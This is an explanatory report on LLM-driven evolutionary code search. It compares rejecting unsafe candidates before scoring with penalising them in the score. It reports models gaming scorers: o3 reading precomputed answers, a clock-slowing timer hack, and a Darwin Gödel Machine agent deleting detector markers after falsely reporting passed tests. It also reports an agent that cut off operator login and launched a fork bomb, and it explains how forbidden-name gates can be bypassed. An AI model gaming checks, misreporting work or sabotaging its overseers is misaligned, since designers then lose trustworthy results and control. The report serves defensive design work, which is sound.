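# Rejecting Unsafe Code Changes Before Scoring Versus Penalising Them in the Score

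## How automated code search works and where an unsafe change can be stopped

Automated code search improves a computer program by using one piece of software to rewrite it repeatedly and another to score each version. The best-scoring versions become the starting points for more rewriting. The method comes from evolutionary computation, which used random change and selection to find solutions long before language models existed. Today a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, usually does the rewriting. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) list mathematical constructions, scheduling rules and low-level code for graphics chips among the uses so far.

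The search keeps changes that score well, but such a change may not improve the program, or may improve it while breaking a rule the designer cares about. Designers disagree about how to handle these changes.

### The search loop

A *candidate* is a proposed version of the program, made by changing an earlier version called its *parent*. The *proposer* is whatever writes the change. The *scorer* is the code that runs a candidate and returns its *score*, the number the search is meant to raise. Much of the literature uses "evaluator" for the scorer and "fitness" for the score.

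Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and it is now a commercial service documented in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. OpenEvolve is an open-source system with the same basic design, and anyone can run it with a language model of their choice.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print the whole loop as six lines of code. In words:

1. The system draws a parent from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few others to serve as inspiration.
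2. It builds a prompt from the parent's code, the other programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. The proposer replies with an edit: a passage to find in the parent, and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edit, which yields a new candidate.
5. The scorer runs the candidate and returns a score, or several.
6. The candidate and its score go into the database, and the next draw begins.

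A run may repeat this loop hundreds or thousands of times. The proposer is normally given only part of the program to edit. The designer marks the start and end of this *editable region* with comment lines, and the code outside it is meant to stay unchanged. The scorer stays fixed too. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a report for mathematicians on using AlphaEvolve, states that the system therefore optimises whatever objective the fixed code measures.

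The score influences the search through the draw in step 1. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used the ratio from OpenEvolve's settings, drawing the parent from the top fifth of candidates by score 70 per cent of the time and from the other four fifths otherwise. They also split the population into five pools of at most five candidates each. If the draw happens within each pool, the top fifth of a full pool is a single program, and about 70 per cent of that pool's new candidates descend directly from its top scorer. The system also occasionally copies top scorers into a neighbouring pool. A candidate with a falsely high score can therefore become the ancestor of most later candidates.

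### Three kinds of unsafe change

*Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing the task the designer wanted it to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns during training to get more of a numerical reward. People now use it more loosely. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, applies it to any way a model cheats on a task, though METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that the models earn no actual reward from its tests. In a code search, the "reward" is the score that decides which candidates become parents.

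Not every unsafe change is reward hacking in the strict sense, and it helps to sort them by what the code does.

Some candidates tamper with the scorer. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. The routine o3 wrote searched the running test program for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

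Other candidates break a stated rule, such as a ban on certain imports (an import loads code from outside the program) or on edits outside the editable region. One of METR's tasks allowed only a small set of operations from a standard machine-learning library. On many runs the models used forbidden operations, and they often scored very well. METR left that task out of its reward-hacking count because it could not tell whether the models were exploiting a lax scorer or had forgotten the instruction. The motive matters little to the designer of a code search, since the candidate breaks the rule either way. A candidate that satisfies all the rules is *feasible*, a term from constrained optimisation.

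Ordinary-looking code that exploits a weak test is difficult to handle. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over the software that surrounds a coding model, intended to make the model produce secure code. The winning version scored a perfect 100 on the search's 30 tasks, with every attack blocked, but when the researchers read the code it produced, they found that it was not secure.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even plainer case, from a search for a rule to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. One candidate was missing five characters from the end of a line, so it discarded nothing and scored as well as a model with its memory intact. The change looks like a typo rather than sabotage. A later edit removed the same five characters from a function outside the editable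 region, so that edit also broke the rules.

### A sorting routine and a slow clock

Suppose a designer wants a faster sorting routine, a task that Google Cloud's manual and OpenEvolve's introduction also use as an example. The existing routine, the baseline, takes 10 seconds to sort a long test list. The scorer loads a candidate, reads the computer's clock, calls the candidate's sorting function, checks that the output is in ascending order, and reads the clock again. The score is the speed-up, which is 10 divided by the number of seconds between the two clock readings, so the baseline scores 1.

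One candidate uses a better algorithm. It finishes in 5 seconds and scores 2. Call it the faster sort.

Another candidate, which this report calls the timer hack, leaves the algorithm alone and adds a line that replaces the clock function with one running at a thousandth of the normal speed. The scorer loaded the candidate into its own process, so the two share a clock. The sorting still takes 10 seconds, but the clock shows 0.01, so the score is 1,000. The timer hack passes the output check because the output is in order. If parents were drawn the way Ishibashi and colleagues drew them, it would be the most likely parent in its pool from then on.

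The other kinds of unsafe change can occur in the same set-up. If the designer has forbidden outside sorting libraries, a candidate that uses one may really be fast but still breaks the rule. The output check is also weak because it tests only the order. A candidate that removes duplicate entries before sorting has less to sort and still passes, even though its output is missing data.

### Four places to stop the timer hack

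The earliest chance comes before the candidate runs. A *gate* is a check that a candidate must pass before the system runs and scores it. Here a gate could scan the source for any line that assigns something new to the clock function. Google Cloud advises its customers to do something similar: parse every candidate into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code, and look for a handful of commands such as `eval`, `exec` and `setattr`, which let a program run text as code or rewrite parts of itself. If the timer hack fails the gate, nobody ever learns that it would have scored 1,000. (AlphaEvolve's optional checking stages, which try a candidate on easy cases before hard ones, come a little later, because they already involve running it.)

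The next opportunity to stop an unsafe change is while the candidate runs. The scorer can run the candidate in a separate process and time it with a clock in its own process. The added line still executes, but it slows down a clock that the scorer never reads. The scorer's own clock shows 10 seconds, so the timer hack scores 1, the same as the baseline. This is called *isolation*, and unlike the gate, it doesn't require anyone to recognise the timer hack.

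*Progress over Points* (2025) describes a related technique, used in a search for faster ways to train a small language model. The proposer may change any part of the code, but when the candidate runs, the system restores its own choice of training and validation data and its own formula for measuring the model's errors.

If the scorer has no such protection and returns 1,000, the designer can still lower the score with a penalty or a replacement score. A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the score of a candidate that breaks a rule. A *replacement score* is a fixed, very low score recorded in place of the measured one. Both leave the candidate with a lower number, but under a penalty the measured score still counts. With a penalty of 10, the timer hack scores 990, far above the faster sort's 2. With a replacement score of −1, it ranks below the faster sort.

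Last, the designer can leave the score alone and keep the candidate from becoming a parent. In Vesper, a system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second AI agent reads each scored candidate's code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper keeps those it judges to be exploits out of the pool of parents. OpenEvolve has an optional hook, `admit`, for the same purpose. The designer supplies a function that accepts or rejects each scored candidate.

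A check this late can use evidence that did not exist earlier, especially the score. On one set of tasks, METR found its cases by picking out suspiciously high scores and reading the code by hand, and a 1,000-fold speed-up would stand out on any such list. But the candidate has already run by then, so the check cannot prevent any side effects of running it.

### The detector and the response

Apart from isolation, each of these interventions combines a *detector*, which decides whether a candidate breaks a rule, with a response to the candidates it flags. The detector might be a text search, a syntax-tree check, or a language model or person reading the code. Its *detection rate* is the share of rule-breaking candidates that it flags, and a *false positive* is a harmless candidate that it flags by mistake. The response is to refuse to run the candidate, lower its score, or keep it out of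 the pool of parents.

How a system detects an unsafe change and how it responds are separate choices, and existing systems combine them in different ways. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade a property that is hard to write into the scorer, such as whether a program is simple. Novikov and colleagues say the same grade can either be added to the scores that steer the search or be used to discard any program that falls short.

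*Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a model to do machine-learning engineering. Its detector is much like Vesper's, a language model that reads code for signs of reward hacking, but it responds differently. It checks code before running it, and gives flagged code a fixed reward of −0.5 instead of running it. This is both a gate and a replacement score. For forbidden commands, Google Cloud similarly advises customers to abort the run and submit a very low score.

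Comparing a gate with a penalty can be misleading if they use different detectors. Suppose one team tries a gate whose detector flags 90 out of 100 timer hacks, and another team tries a penalty whose detector flags 60. The gate lets 10 hacks through, while the penalty leaves 40 with their full scores of 1,000, however large the penalty is. The gate looks better, but this difference comes only from the detectors and would reverse if the teams swapped them.

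To compare rejecting unsafe changes with penalising them, an experimenter has to use the same detector for both and vary only the response to its results. The detector cannot rely on the score, because rejection happens before scoring. Even with the same detector, the two searches will diverge, since each response changes which candidates become parents and therefore which code the detector checks next. *EvilGenie* (2025) studies detectors by themselves, including hidden tests, language-model judges and checks for edited test files, but does not examine how a search should use their results.

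There are three positions on how to respond to unsafe changes. Supporters of rejection would remove a flagged candidate from the search before it runs, without scoring it. Supporters of penalties would run it and lower its score, so that the search can still build on the good parts of the code. Supporters of hardening would instead change the scorer and the editable region, putting the clock where the proposer can't alter it and restricting what the proposer may edit, until a timer hack scores no higher than the baseline.

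## The case for rejecting a change before it is scored

A candidate that breaks a rule can do damage by running, by earning a score, and by serving as a model for later candidates. A gate that rejects the candidate before it runs prevents all three. A penalty still lets it run and earn a score, and only makes it less likely to serve as a model.

### What a gate prevents

The timer hack adds a line of code, and it works because the scorer runs that line. If a gate rejects the change before scoring, none of its code runs, so it can't alter the clock, the scorer or the rest of the machine.

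The code that computes a penalty has no such protection. Suppose the designer of the sorting search subtracts 10,000 from the score of any candidate that replaces the clock, using a function that runs in the same process as the scorer. A candidate can then include a second line that replaces this function with one that subtracts nothing, and it scores 1,000 again however large the penalty is. A designer can prevent this by running the detector beforehand and subtracting the penalty in a separate process, but the candidate still runs, and the penalty is still subtracted from a falsified score.

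That number can be enormous. Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best legitimate solutions reach about 2.636. When they switched off hack detection and used the more capable of their two models, the top recorded score exceeded 10 billion. A penalty of a million would have left that candidate in first place. A candidate that fails a gate gets no measured score, so a high score cannot offset the violation.

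*Kernel Forge* (2026), a system that writes code for graphics chips, also separates admission from scoring. A validator decides only whether a candidate may enter the search, and another component ranks the admitted candidates by speed. However, the validator compiles and runs each candidate to compare its output with known answers, so a candidate can run before it is rejected.

A penalty makes a candidate less likely to become a parent but rarely rules it out. Under Ishibashi and colleagues' settings for drawing parents, the worst program in a full pool of five still becomes the parent in 7.5 per cent of draws, if the four below the top are equally likely. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and they deliberately give every agent in the archive some chance of becoming a parent. A heavily penalised program could also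 appear in a prompt as an example to copy, because the OpenEvolve runs in the circle experiment showed the model three top scorers and two more programs for diversity.

A hack that takes over parent selection could ruin the rest of the search, but the experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues doesn't show that letting hacks into the pool worsened the best legitimate answer. After the runs with detection off had finished, they discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the best score with detection on. Each figure is the better of two runs on a single task, so the other run could have been ruined without affecting it.

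### Building a gate

In the sorting example, the program is one file, and the sorting function is inside its editable region. The scorer and the test list are in separate files. A gate for this search needs four steps, none of which runs the candidate.

The check starts by parsing the code into a syntax tree, and code that doesn't parse fails at once. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Python's built-in `ast` module before compiling anything. In that system, a language model writes and revises code for Nvidia chips over 50 attempts. The check rejects any candidate that patches the timing functions or the evaluation code, changes its own test inputs, or moves work into background processes. A syntax tree is better than a plain text search because it separates names, calls and assignments from comments. A text search for `eval`,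 for example, would flag a comment containing "evaluate".

Next the gate searches the tree for forbidden names. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists seven of them for AlphaEvolve users:

- `sys` and `os` give access to the Python interpreter's internals and to the operating system.
- `inspect` can read the source code of other functions and the variables of functions that are still running, which may include the right answer.
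- `eval` and `exec` run text as code.
- `getattr` and `setattr` read or change part of an object whose name the program supplies as text. A candidate can assemble that text while it runs, so the forbidden name never appears in the source.

This list catches the timer hack only in some spellings. If the added line uses `setattr` to swap the clock function, the gate finds it. But the plain assignment `time.perf_counter = slow_clock` does the same thing without using any of the seven names. Each new ban still leaves other spellings. If the designer added a rule against assigning to any part of an imported module, the candidate could swap the clock function through the module's internal dictionary.

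The alternative is to list what the code may use and reject everything else. A sorting function needs its own variables and a few built-in functions such as `len` and `range`. It doesn't need imports, or the double-underscore attributes that lead from any Python object back to the interpreter's internals. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a gate that works partly this way. It checks model-written code for AI chips, where the main function may call only the chip routine and an approved list of utilities for allocating and reshaping data. The gate also follows calls through helper functions, so a candidate can't pass by defining a routine that it never uses. In a more complex task, a strict list would reject plenty of harmless code.

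The search for names covers only what the proposer was supposed to write, so the gate must also compare everything outside the editable region with the original. Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve doesn't enforce this boundary when it applies search-and-replace edits, and that its default prompt shows the model the edit format without mentioning the region's markers. They had to discard the program from iteration 1264 and report one from iteration 1073, which came from a lineage where the locked code happened to be unchanged.

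Google Cloud suggests comparing either the text or the syntax trees. A text comparison rejects a candidate even if only a comment changed, while a tree comparison ignores comments. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark for speeding up real software, uses a tree comparison that ignores comments and strings (pieces of text inside the program) to filter out edits that change nothing of substance. A gate shouldn't ignore strings, because a string can hold a file path or a test answer. The gate should also take the region's boundaries from the original program, since the markers are comments and a candidate could move them.

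The last step checks whether the other files have changed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The designer records the hashes of the scorer and the test list where the proposer can't write, then recomputes them before each scoring. This check matters when the proposer is an agent that can edit files itself, or when an earlier candidate has already run on the same machine. If the proposer only returns text and no candidate has run yet, the check is unlikely to find a change.

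The table shows how the checks apply to the sorting search, assuming that edits elsewhere avoid the seven names and that the allow-list applies only to the editable region.

| Candidate | Google's seven names | Allow-list | Comparison with the original | File hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster sort | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Timer hack using `setattr` | reject | reject | pass | pass |
| Timer hack using plain assignment | pass | reject | pass | pass |
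| Outside sorting library | pass | reject | pass | pass |
| Edit outside the editable region | pass | pass | reject | pass |
| Edit to the scorer's file | pass | pass | pass | reject |
| Removing duplicates before sorting | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The bottom row is a reminder that some violations leave no trace in the text. Every line of that candidate is ordinary code.

A gate also needs a rule for what happens after a rejection. Tam and colleagues mark a failing candidate as invalid, and it can never count as the best attempt on its task. But their prompts draw on a history of earlier attempts, including their code. A designer who wants to keep rejected code away from the proposer also has to remove it from that history.

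### Google's three stages for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends dividing the scorer, which customers write themselves, into validation, verification and evaluation stages. AlphaEvolve never runs the scorer. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, customers host and run it, then send back the scores. Google Cloud offers no experiment to support the design, so its recommendation isn't evidence that the design works best.

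Validation, a gate in the sense used here, checks syntax and looks for security violations without running the candidate's main logic. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* adds policy checks on whether the code should run even if it works. These cover security, compliance and any outside code the candidate would bring in.

If a candidate fails validation, the scorer skips the remaining stages and returns a score of −1e12 (minus one trillion), with zeros for the performance measures. Stopping early protects the machines and saves time. Google Cloud advises keeping a full evaluation to about ten minutes, so rejecting 100 candidates at validation could save up to 16 hours of machine time.

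Verification runs the surviving candidates in an isolated environment and tests whether they behave correctly. At this stage the advice changes to giving each candidate partial credit for the share of tests it passes. Evaluation then measures whatever the customer wants to improve, such as speed or memory use.

Google Cloud's guidance on the middle stage is inconsistent. *Quantify the optimization target* tells customers to keep correctness "as a hard gate, not part of the reward function", and calls this the primary defence against gaming the metric. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends expressing even hard constraints as soft penalties, so that the search gets a signal when a candidate comes closer to satisfying them. The company favours rejecting code that looks dangerous, but recommends both rejection and penalties for code that is merely wrong.

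#### Why −1e12 amounts to a rejection

Google Cloud puts −1e12, which it calls a "massive flat search penalty", in the score field, where it replaces the candidate's score. The scorer stops before measuring the candidate, so no gain in speed can offset the penalty, and a timer hack that would have scored 1,000 gets the same −1e12 as a broken program that would have scored nothing.

Elsewhere the company suggests a score of −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail validation, and says that AlphaEvolve "ignores these programs". For forbidden names it recommends returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing", which also makes AlphaEvolve ignore the program. By this account, the large negative scores and `None` are different ways to reject a program.

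In other search systems, a replacement score works as a rejection only if it is lower than any score an honest candidate could get, and it is easy to choose one that is too high. Google Cloud tells customers who want to reduce running time to use the negative of the time in milliseconds as the score. The baseline sort takes 10 seconds, so it scores −10,000 and would tie with a rejected candidate given the suggested replacement score closest to zero. A replacement score of −1e12 avoids the tie, since an honest sort would have to run for more than 30 years to score that low.

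The search must also avoid drawing parents from the bottom of the ranking. With the circle-packing experiment's settings, a candidate scored −1e12 would be the worst in its pool but would keep its 7.5 per cent chance of being drawn as a parent for as long as it stayed there. Using `None` solves both problems where the system supports it.

#### When breaking a constraint pays

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* names "constraint penalty ignoring" as one risk when the customer defines the objective as the score minus a weighted penalty. Suppose the best sorting program that follows the rules scores 2, while one that uses a forbidden library scores 6 and incurs a weighted penalty of 3. The program that breaks the rules ends up with 3 and wins. The search has optimised the formula correctly, because the violation adds 4 to the score and the penalty subtracts only 3.

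Google Cloud advises raising the penalty's weight substantially. If the behaviour continues, it suggests adding a line to the problem description: "Solutions violating constraint X are invalid regardless of score." Its fallback for a failing penalty is therefore to describe a gate to the model, but a sentence in a prompt can't enforce one. Tam and colleagues give their model similar instructions and say they don't rely on them for enforcement.

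### When the detector sits inside the editable code

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a clear example of an instruction failing. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues had the agent improve its own ability to solve programming tasks. In a smaller experiment, they asked it to fix a fault in the language model it ran on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its results instead of using its tools. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

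To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the record whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each new agent attempted three programming tasks and received an average score between 0 and 2. It could earn up to 1 point by avoiding imaginary tool calls, and the rest only if it avoided them and also used tools in every exchange with the model.

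The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating, and its lineage had tried measures such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the output. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector could not detect the underlying fault without the markers, but the fault remained.

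The edit looks like routine tidying. The agent replaced the markers with a structured record of the same tool calls and added a comment saying it was using a structured format instead of text markers. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might well have approved it.

The researchers had hidden the functions that searched for the markers, and they report that this kind of hacking happened more often when those functions were visible. But the agent could edit the code that produced the markers, so hiding the search functions protected only part of the detector.

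A larger penalty would not have helped here, because a penalty for imaginary tool calls would have depended on the same detector, which found none. A gate that relied on the markers would have let agent 114 through for the same reason. The third step of the gate above would have caught it if the few lines that write the markers had been treated as protected code and compared with the original before scoring. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

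*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) uses a boundary of this kind in a system that searches for programs to control a simulated robot. A coding agent with command-line access proposes the changes. It has up to 150 turns for each change and can edit many files and run its own tests. It works in a separate workspace that doesn't contain the scorer code, the benchmark data splits or the judging model's prompts. Its requests to the robot go through an intermediary program that passes on only approved calls. When the agent submits a new version, an integrity check rejects it if any protected files have changed.

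An early run persuaded Elmaaroufi and colleagues that they needed to reject unsafe changes before scoring them. They had told an agent to stop hard-coding solutions to individual trials. It responded by cutting off the operator's remote login and launching a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until it overwhelms the machine. They concluded that instructions in ordinary language are not enough to contain an agent optimising for a score.

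The incident also complicates the case for gates. The agent did this while working on a change, so a gate between the proposer and the scorer would have acted too late. A gate can ensure that bad code never runs only if the proposer cannot run code itself. Many current systems use coding agents that can, so the workspace in those systems needs its own protection.

### What a gate adds to isolation

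Isolation also stops the timer hack, even if nobody recognises it, so one could object that good isolation makes gates unnecessary.

Scoring can be isolated very thoroughly from the agent's code. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) treats all code from the agent as potentially hostile. Its scorer rebuilds the program from source instead of using compiled files the agent left behind. It then runs the program under a user account that can't write to the reward file or read the expected answers, and it shuts down the agent's processes before computing the reward. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs both its timer and its accuracy test in processes that the candidate can't reach. It describes a hack that starts the real work on a separate GPU queue and returns immediately, so that a timer in the same process measures almost nothing. An outside timer covers the whole interval, whichever queue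 the work is on.

Both designs deal with tampering better than a list of forbidden names could, but tampering is only one kind of violation. If a sorting candidate is fast because it uses a banned outside library, an isolated scorer will measure its speed correctly and give it a high score, and the search will build on it. The same problem arises with chip code. Tam and colleagues want the model to write its own routines, but a candidate that uses an existing library for all the work can still be correct and accurately timed. Their gate rejects such a candidate for breaking the rule.

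Isolation also leaves the offending code in the program. Under an isolated scorer the timer hack scores 1, the same as the baseline, so it can stay in the pool and have descendants. One of them might combine the line that slows the clock with a better algorithm and score 2 because of the algorithm alone. If that program wins, the designer installs a sorting routine that slows the clock of any application that loads it. A gate would have removed the line when it first appeared.

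Isolation itself can also have gaps. A candidate and the reference program may run one after the other on the same graphics chip, whose memory can keep its contents between runs. Tam and colleagues describe a trick in which the candidate requests a block of memory without filling it in, receives the block that still holds the reference answer, and passes the accuracy test without doing all the work. They fixed this by keeping the reference answer in memory until the test was over, so that the candidate couldn't receive that block. But someone had to know about the leak first, which weakens the claim that isolation works without anyone recognising the hack.

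Several systems therefore use both. Tam and colleagues inspect the code first, then run whatever passes with protections in place, and Google Cloud's validation and verification stages follow the same order. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for chip code, combines a language model that reads the source with separate processes and a check on the timing functions. The check records the memory addresses of those functions before the candidate runs and compares them afterwards. If the candidate has swapped the clock for another function, the address will differ, whether the code used `setattr`, a plain assignment or a method that no rule bans. By then the candidate has already run, so the check can void its score but can't undo anything else it did.

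## The case for penalising a violation in the score

A gate throws away everything in a candidate that breaks a rule, including any part worth keeping. Researchers in evolutionary computation were arguing about this long before language models wrote code. They call rejection the *death penalty*, and many of them regard it as a crude method that wastes information. Their usual alternative is to score the candidate anyway and subtract something for the violation:

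penalised score = score − weight × amount of violation

The amount is zero for a feasible candidate and grows as the candidate gets further from satisfying the rule. The weight sets how many points a candidate loses per unit of violation. Suppose the sorting routine may use at most 500 megabytes of memory, and the weight is 0.01 per megabyte. A candidate that scores 3 but uses 540 megabytes is 40 megabytes over the limit, so it loses 0.4 and ends up with 2.6. If there are several rules, each has its own weight and the designer subtracts the total penalty. *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) gives this as the general form and notes that designers often square the violation, which penalises large violations disproportionately.

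### Crossing a forbidden gap

A small example shows why someone might keep a candidate that breaks a rule. Suppose a search adjusts a whole number x between 0 and 10. The score is x, and each change raises or lowers x by 1. A rule forbids 4, 5, 9 and 10, so the best allowed answer is 8.

If the search uses the death penalty and has reached 3, it can go back to 2, but it can't keep 4, so it never finds 6, 7 or 8. The feasible values form two separate regions, and the only path between them goes through forbidden values.

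Now let the amount of violation be the distance to the nearest permitted value. The table shows the penalised scores for three weights.

| x | Violation | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1.1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | −6 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.9 | −5 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | −1 |
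| 10 | 2 | 9 | 7.8 | −10 |

With a weight of 1.1, moving from 3 to 4 lowers the score by only a tenth of a point. A search that keeps several candidates, not just the best one, will probably keep 4, and from there it can reach 5 and then 6. Since 8 still scores higher than 9 and 10, the final answer is feasible. A weight of 0.5 makes the gap even easier to cross, but the search then finishes on 10, which breaks the rule. With a weight of 10, the candidate at 4 ranks below everything from 0 to 3, and the search is almost as stuck as before. Similarly, Michalewicz notes in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* that one penalty scheme is equivalent to rejection if its weights are too large.

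The weight of 1.1 follows the *minimum penalty rule*, which says the penalty should be as low as possible while still preventing any infeasible candidate from scoring best. In many problems the best feasible answer lies right at the edge of the feasible region, as 8 does here. Coello Coello explains that a heavy penalty quickly drives the search into the interior of that region and makes it hard to get back to the edge. The rule is difficult to apply because the designer often doesn't know where the edge is.

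### How badly the death penalty does

According to Coello Coello, the death penalty suits only problems whose feasible region is convex and fills a reasonably large part of the search space. In a convex region, the straight line between any two feasible points stays feasible, so there is no gap to cross. The method also needs at least one feasible initial candidate. Otherwise, every candidate scores zero, and the search stalls because it can't rank them.

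A code search usually avoids the stall because it starts from a program that works. But a feasible start doesn't fix the other weakness. Michalewicz reports tests on five numerical problems in which between 0 and 0.5 per cent of the search space was feasible. Rejection did worse than the other methods he discusses, even with the advantage of starting from feasible candidates.

Coit and Smith compared the death penalty with an adaptive penalty on a heavily constrained engineering problem, designing a system for reliability. Their adaptive penalty grows with the gap between the best score of any candidate so far and the best score of a feasible one, and shrinks as the gap narrows. Coello Coello reports that the adaptive penalty produced better final designs and converged better.

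His own experiments are less one-sided. He tested the death penalty and four graded penalties on three standard design problems. The death penalty had the worst average on the first problem. It beat a penalty that grew during the run on the second, a welded beam, and had the best average of the five methods on the third, a pressure vessel. These differences are small. The average cost of the pressure vessel was 6,617 with the death penalty and 6,656 with the next best method, while the standard deviation between runs was over 300 for all five. He concludes that the death penalty "may be sufficient in some applications" when nothing is known about the problem.

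The classical evidence against rejection is strongest where feasible solutions are rare or scattered. Whether feasible programs are rare or scattered depends on the rule. Most sensible programs don't modify the clock, so a ban on replacing it removes almost nothing a designer would want. A requirement to pass every test removes far more, including programs that are nearly right.

### A refactor that fails halfway

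Programmers often have to break a program temporarily to improve it. Suppose the sorting routine has one function that splits a long list into blocks and sorts each block, and another that merges the blocks. Copying the blocks wastes time, so a better design would pass their positions in the list instead.

The first change makes the splitting function return positions. The merging function still expects copies, so any list long enough to be split now comes out wrong. Short lists never reach the merging function, so they still sort correctly. If three of the scorer's five tests use short lists, this candidate passes those three. The second change makes the merging function read positions. All five tests pass, and the routine takes 4 seconds instead of 10.

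The death penalty removes the half-finished version before anything can build on it. Reversing the order of the changes doesn't help, since a merging function that expects positions fails when it receives copies. With partial credit for the three passing tests, the half-finished version can stay in the pool at a low rank and occasionally become a parent. The previous section treated that chance of becoming a parent as a drawback of penalties, because a timer hack has it too, but in a refactor it is the whole benefit of using them.

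How much this matters depends on the size of the changes. The number search could move only one step at a time, but a language model can rewrite both functions in a single edit without ever producing the broken version. The argument is stronger when a redesign is too large for the model to get right in one attempt, or when the search restricts each edit to a small passage. The classical experiments can't show how common such cases are, because their candidates were mostly lists of numbers.

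### Partial credit and distance

Google Cloud recommends that AlphaEvolve customers give partial credit, which suits the refactor. A program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8, because a score of `None` would throw away useful feedback. The company advises grading even hard system constraints, so a sort that uses 540 megabytes would rank above one that uses 5,000, although neither is acceptable.

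The two recommendations use different kinds of measurement, a distance (megabytes over a limit) and a count (the share of tests passed). According to Coello Coello's summary of their 1989 guidelines, Richardson and colleagues found that penalties based on distance from feasibility performed better than those based only on the number of broken constraints. When a problem had few constraints and few feasible solutions, a search using only the count was unlikely to find any solution.

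A suite of five tests can give only six different scores. A candidate that leaves two elements of a long list in the wrong order may fail the same tests as one that returns the list shuffled. The designer could add more tests, or measure directly how far the output is from sorted, for example by the share of neighbouring pairs that are out of order.

Counting satisfied constraints can still be good enough. Coello Coello describes a method by Kuri Morales that scores an infeasible candidate only on how many constraints it satisfies, without calculating its ordinary score. The method solved several difficult problems, though for one of them Kuri Morales first had to run another search to find a feasible starting point.

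Richardson and colleagues based their best penalties on the *completion cost*, which is how far the candidate still is from being feasible. A good penalty is close to the expected completion cost and rarely falls below it. For code, the natural equivalent would be the amount of editing still needed, and test results can be a poor guide to that. For example, a program with one missing bracket may need only one more character even though it fails all five of its tests, while a program built on the wrong idea may pass four of them and need a complete rewrite.

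### Ranking candidates without choosing a weight

All of this leaves the designer with a weight to choose. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, found a way around it. They observed that in a search which selects parents by rank, a weight has an effect only when it changes which of two candidates ranks higher. Their method controls that directly:

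1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Compare each neighbouring pair. If both are feasible, the better score wins.
3. If either is infeasible, make a random choice. With probability P, compare their scores and ignore the violations. Otherwise, compare the violations and ignore the scores.
4. Swap the pair if they are in the wrong order, and sweep through the list again until nothing changes or the number of sweeps equals the number of candidates.

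If P is 1, the rules have no effect. If P is 0, every feasible candidate ranks above every infeasible one. Runarsson and Yao set P to 0.45, which slightly favours feasible candidates but sometimes lets a high-scoring infeasible one rank well.

They tested this on 13 benchmark problems, running each 30 times and keeping the top 30 of 200 candidates in each generation. Their results were better than the best recently published ones on all but one problem. On that problem, the older method had a better average, but stochastic ranking found the best single answer. To check that the ranking caused the improvement, they ran the same search with a penalty that increased over time instead, and stochastic ranking did better on 10 of the 13 problems.

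They also ran the method with P set to 0, which ranks all rule-breakers last and so bears on the dispute over rejection. The results were worse on six problems and about the same on the other seven. One of the six has a feasible region made of small, separate spheres, where a loss would be expected if the search has to cross gaps between them.

Setting P to 0 is still less strict than a gate, because infeasible candidates are compared with each other and the least bad can survive when feasible ones are scarce. Coello Coello describes a similar scheme by Deb, which ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, feasible candidates by score, and infeasible ones by the size of their violation. The scheme needs no weight, and a program's speed can't make up for its use of a banned library. The half-finished refactor would still rank above a candidate that fails every test. Deb's scheme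 is probably the best version of the penalty approach for a designer who will never accept a violation in the final program.

### Security as an objective of its own

The designer can also keep the rule out of the score and maximise compliance as a second objective. *Harmony Harness* does this for security. Its candidates are harnesses, the software around a coding model. It measures the share of tasks where the code a harness produces passes its functional tests and, separately, the share where the code withstands a real attack.

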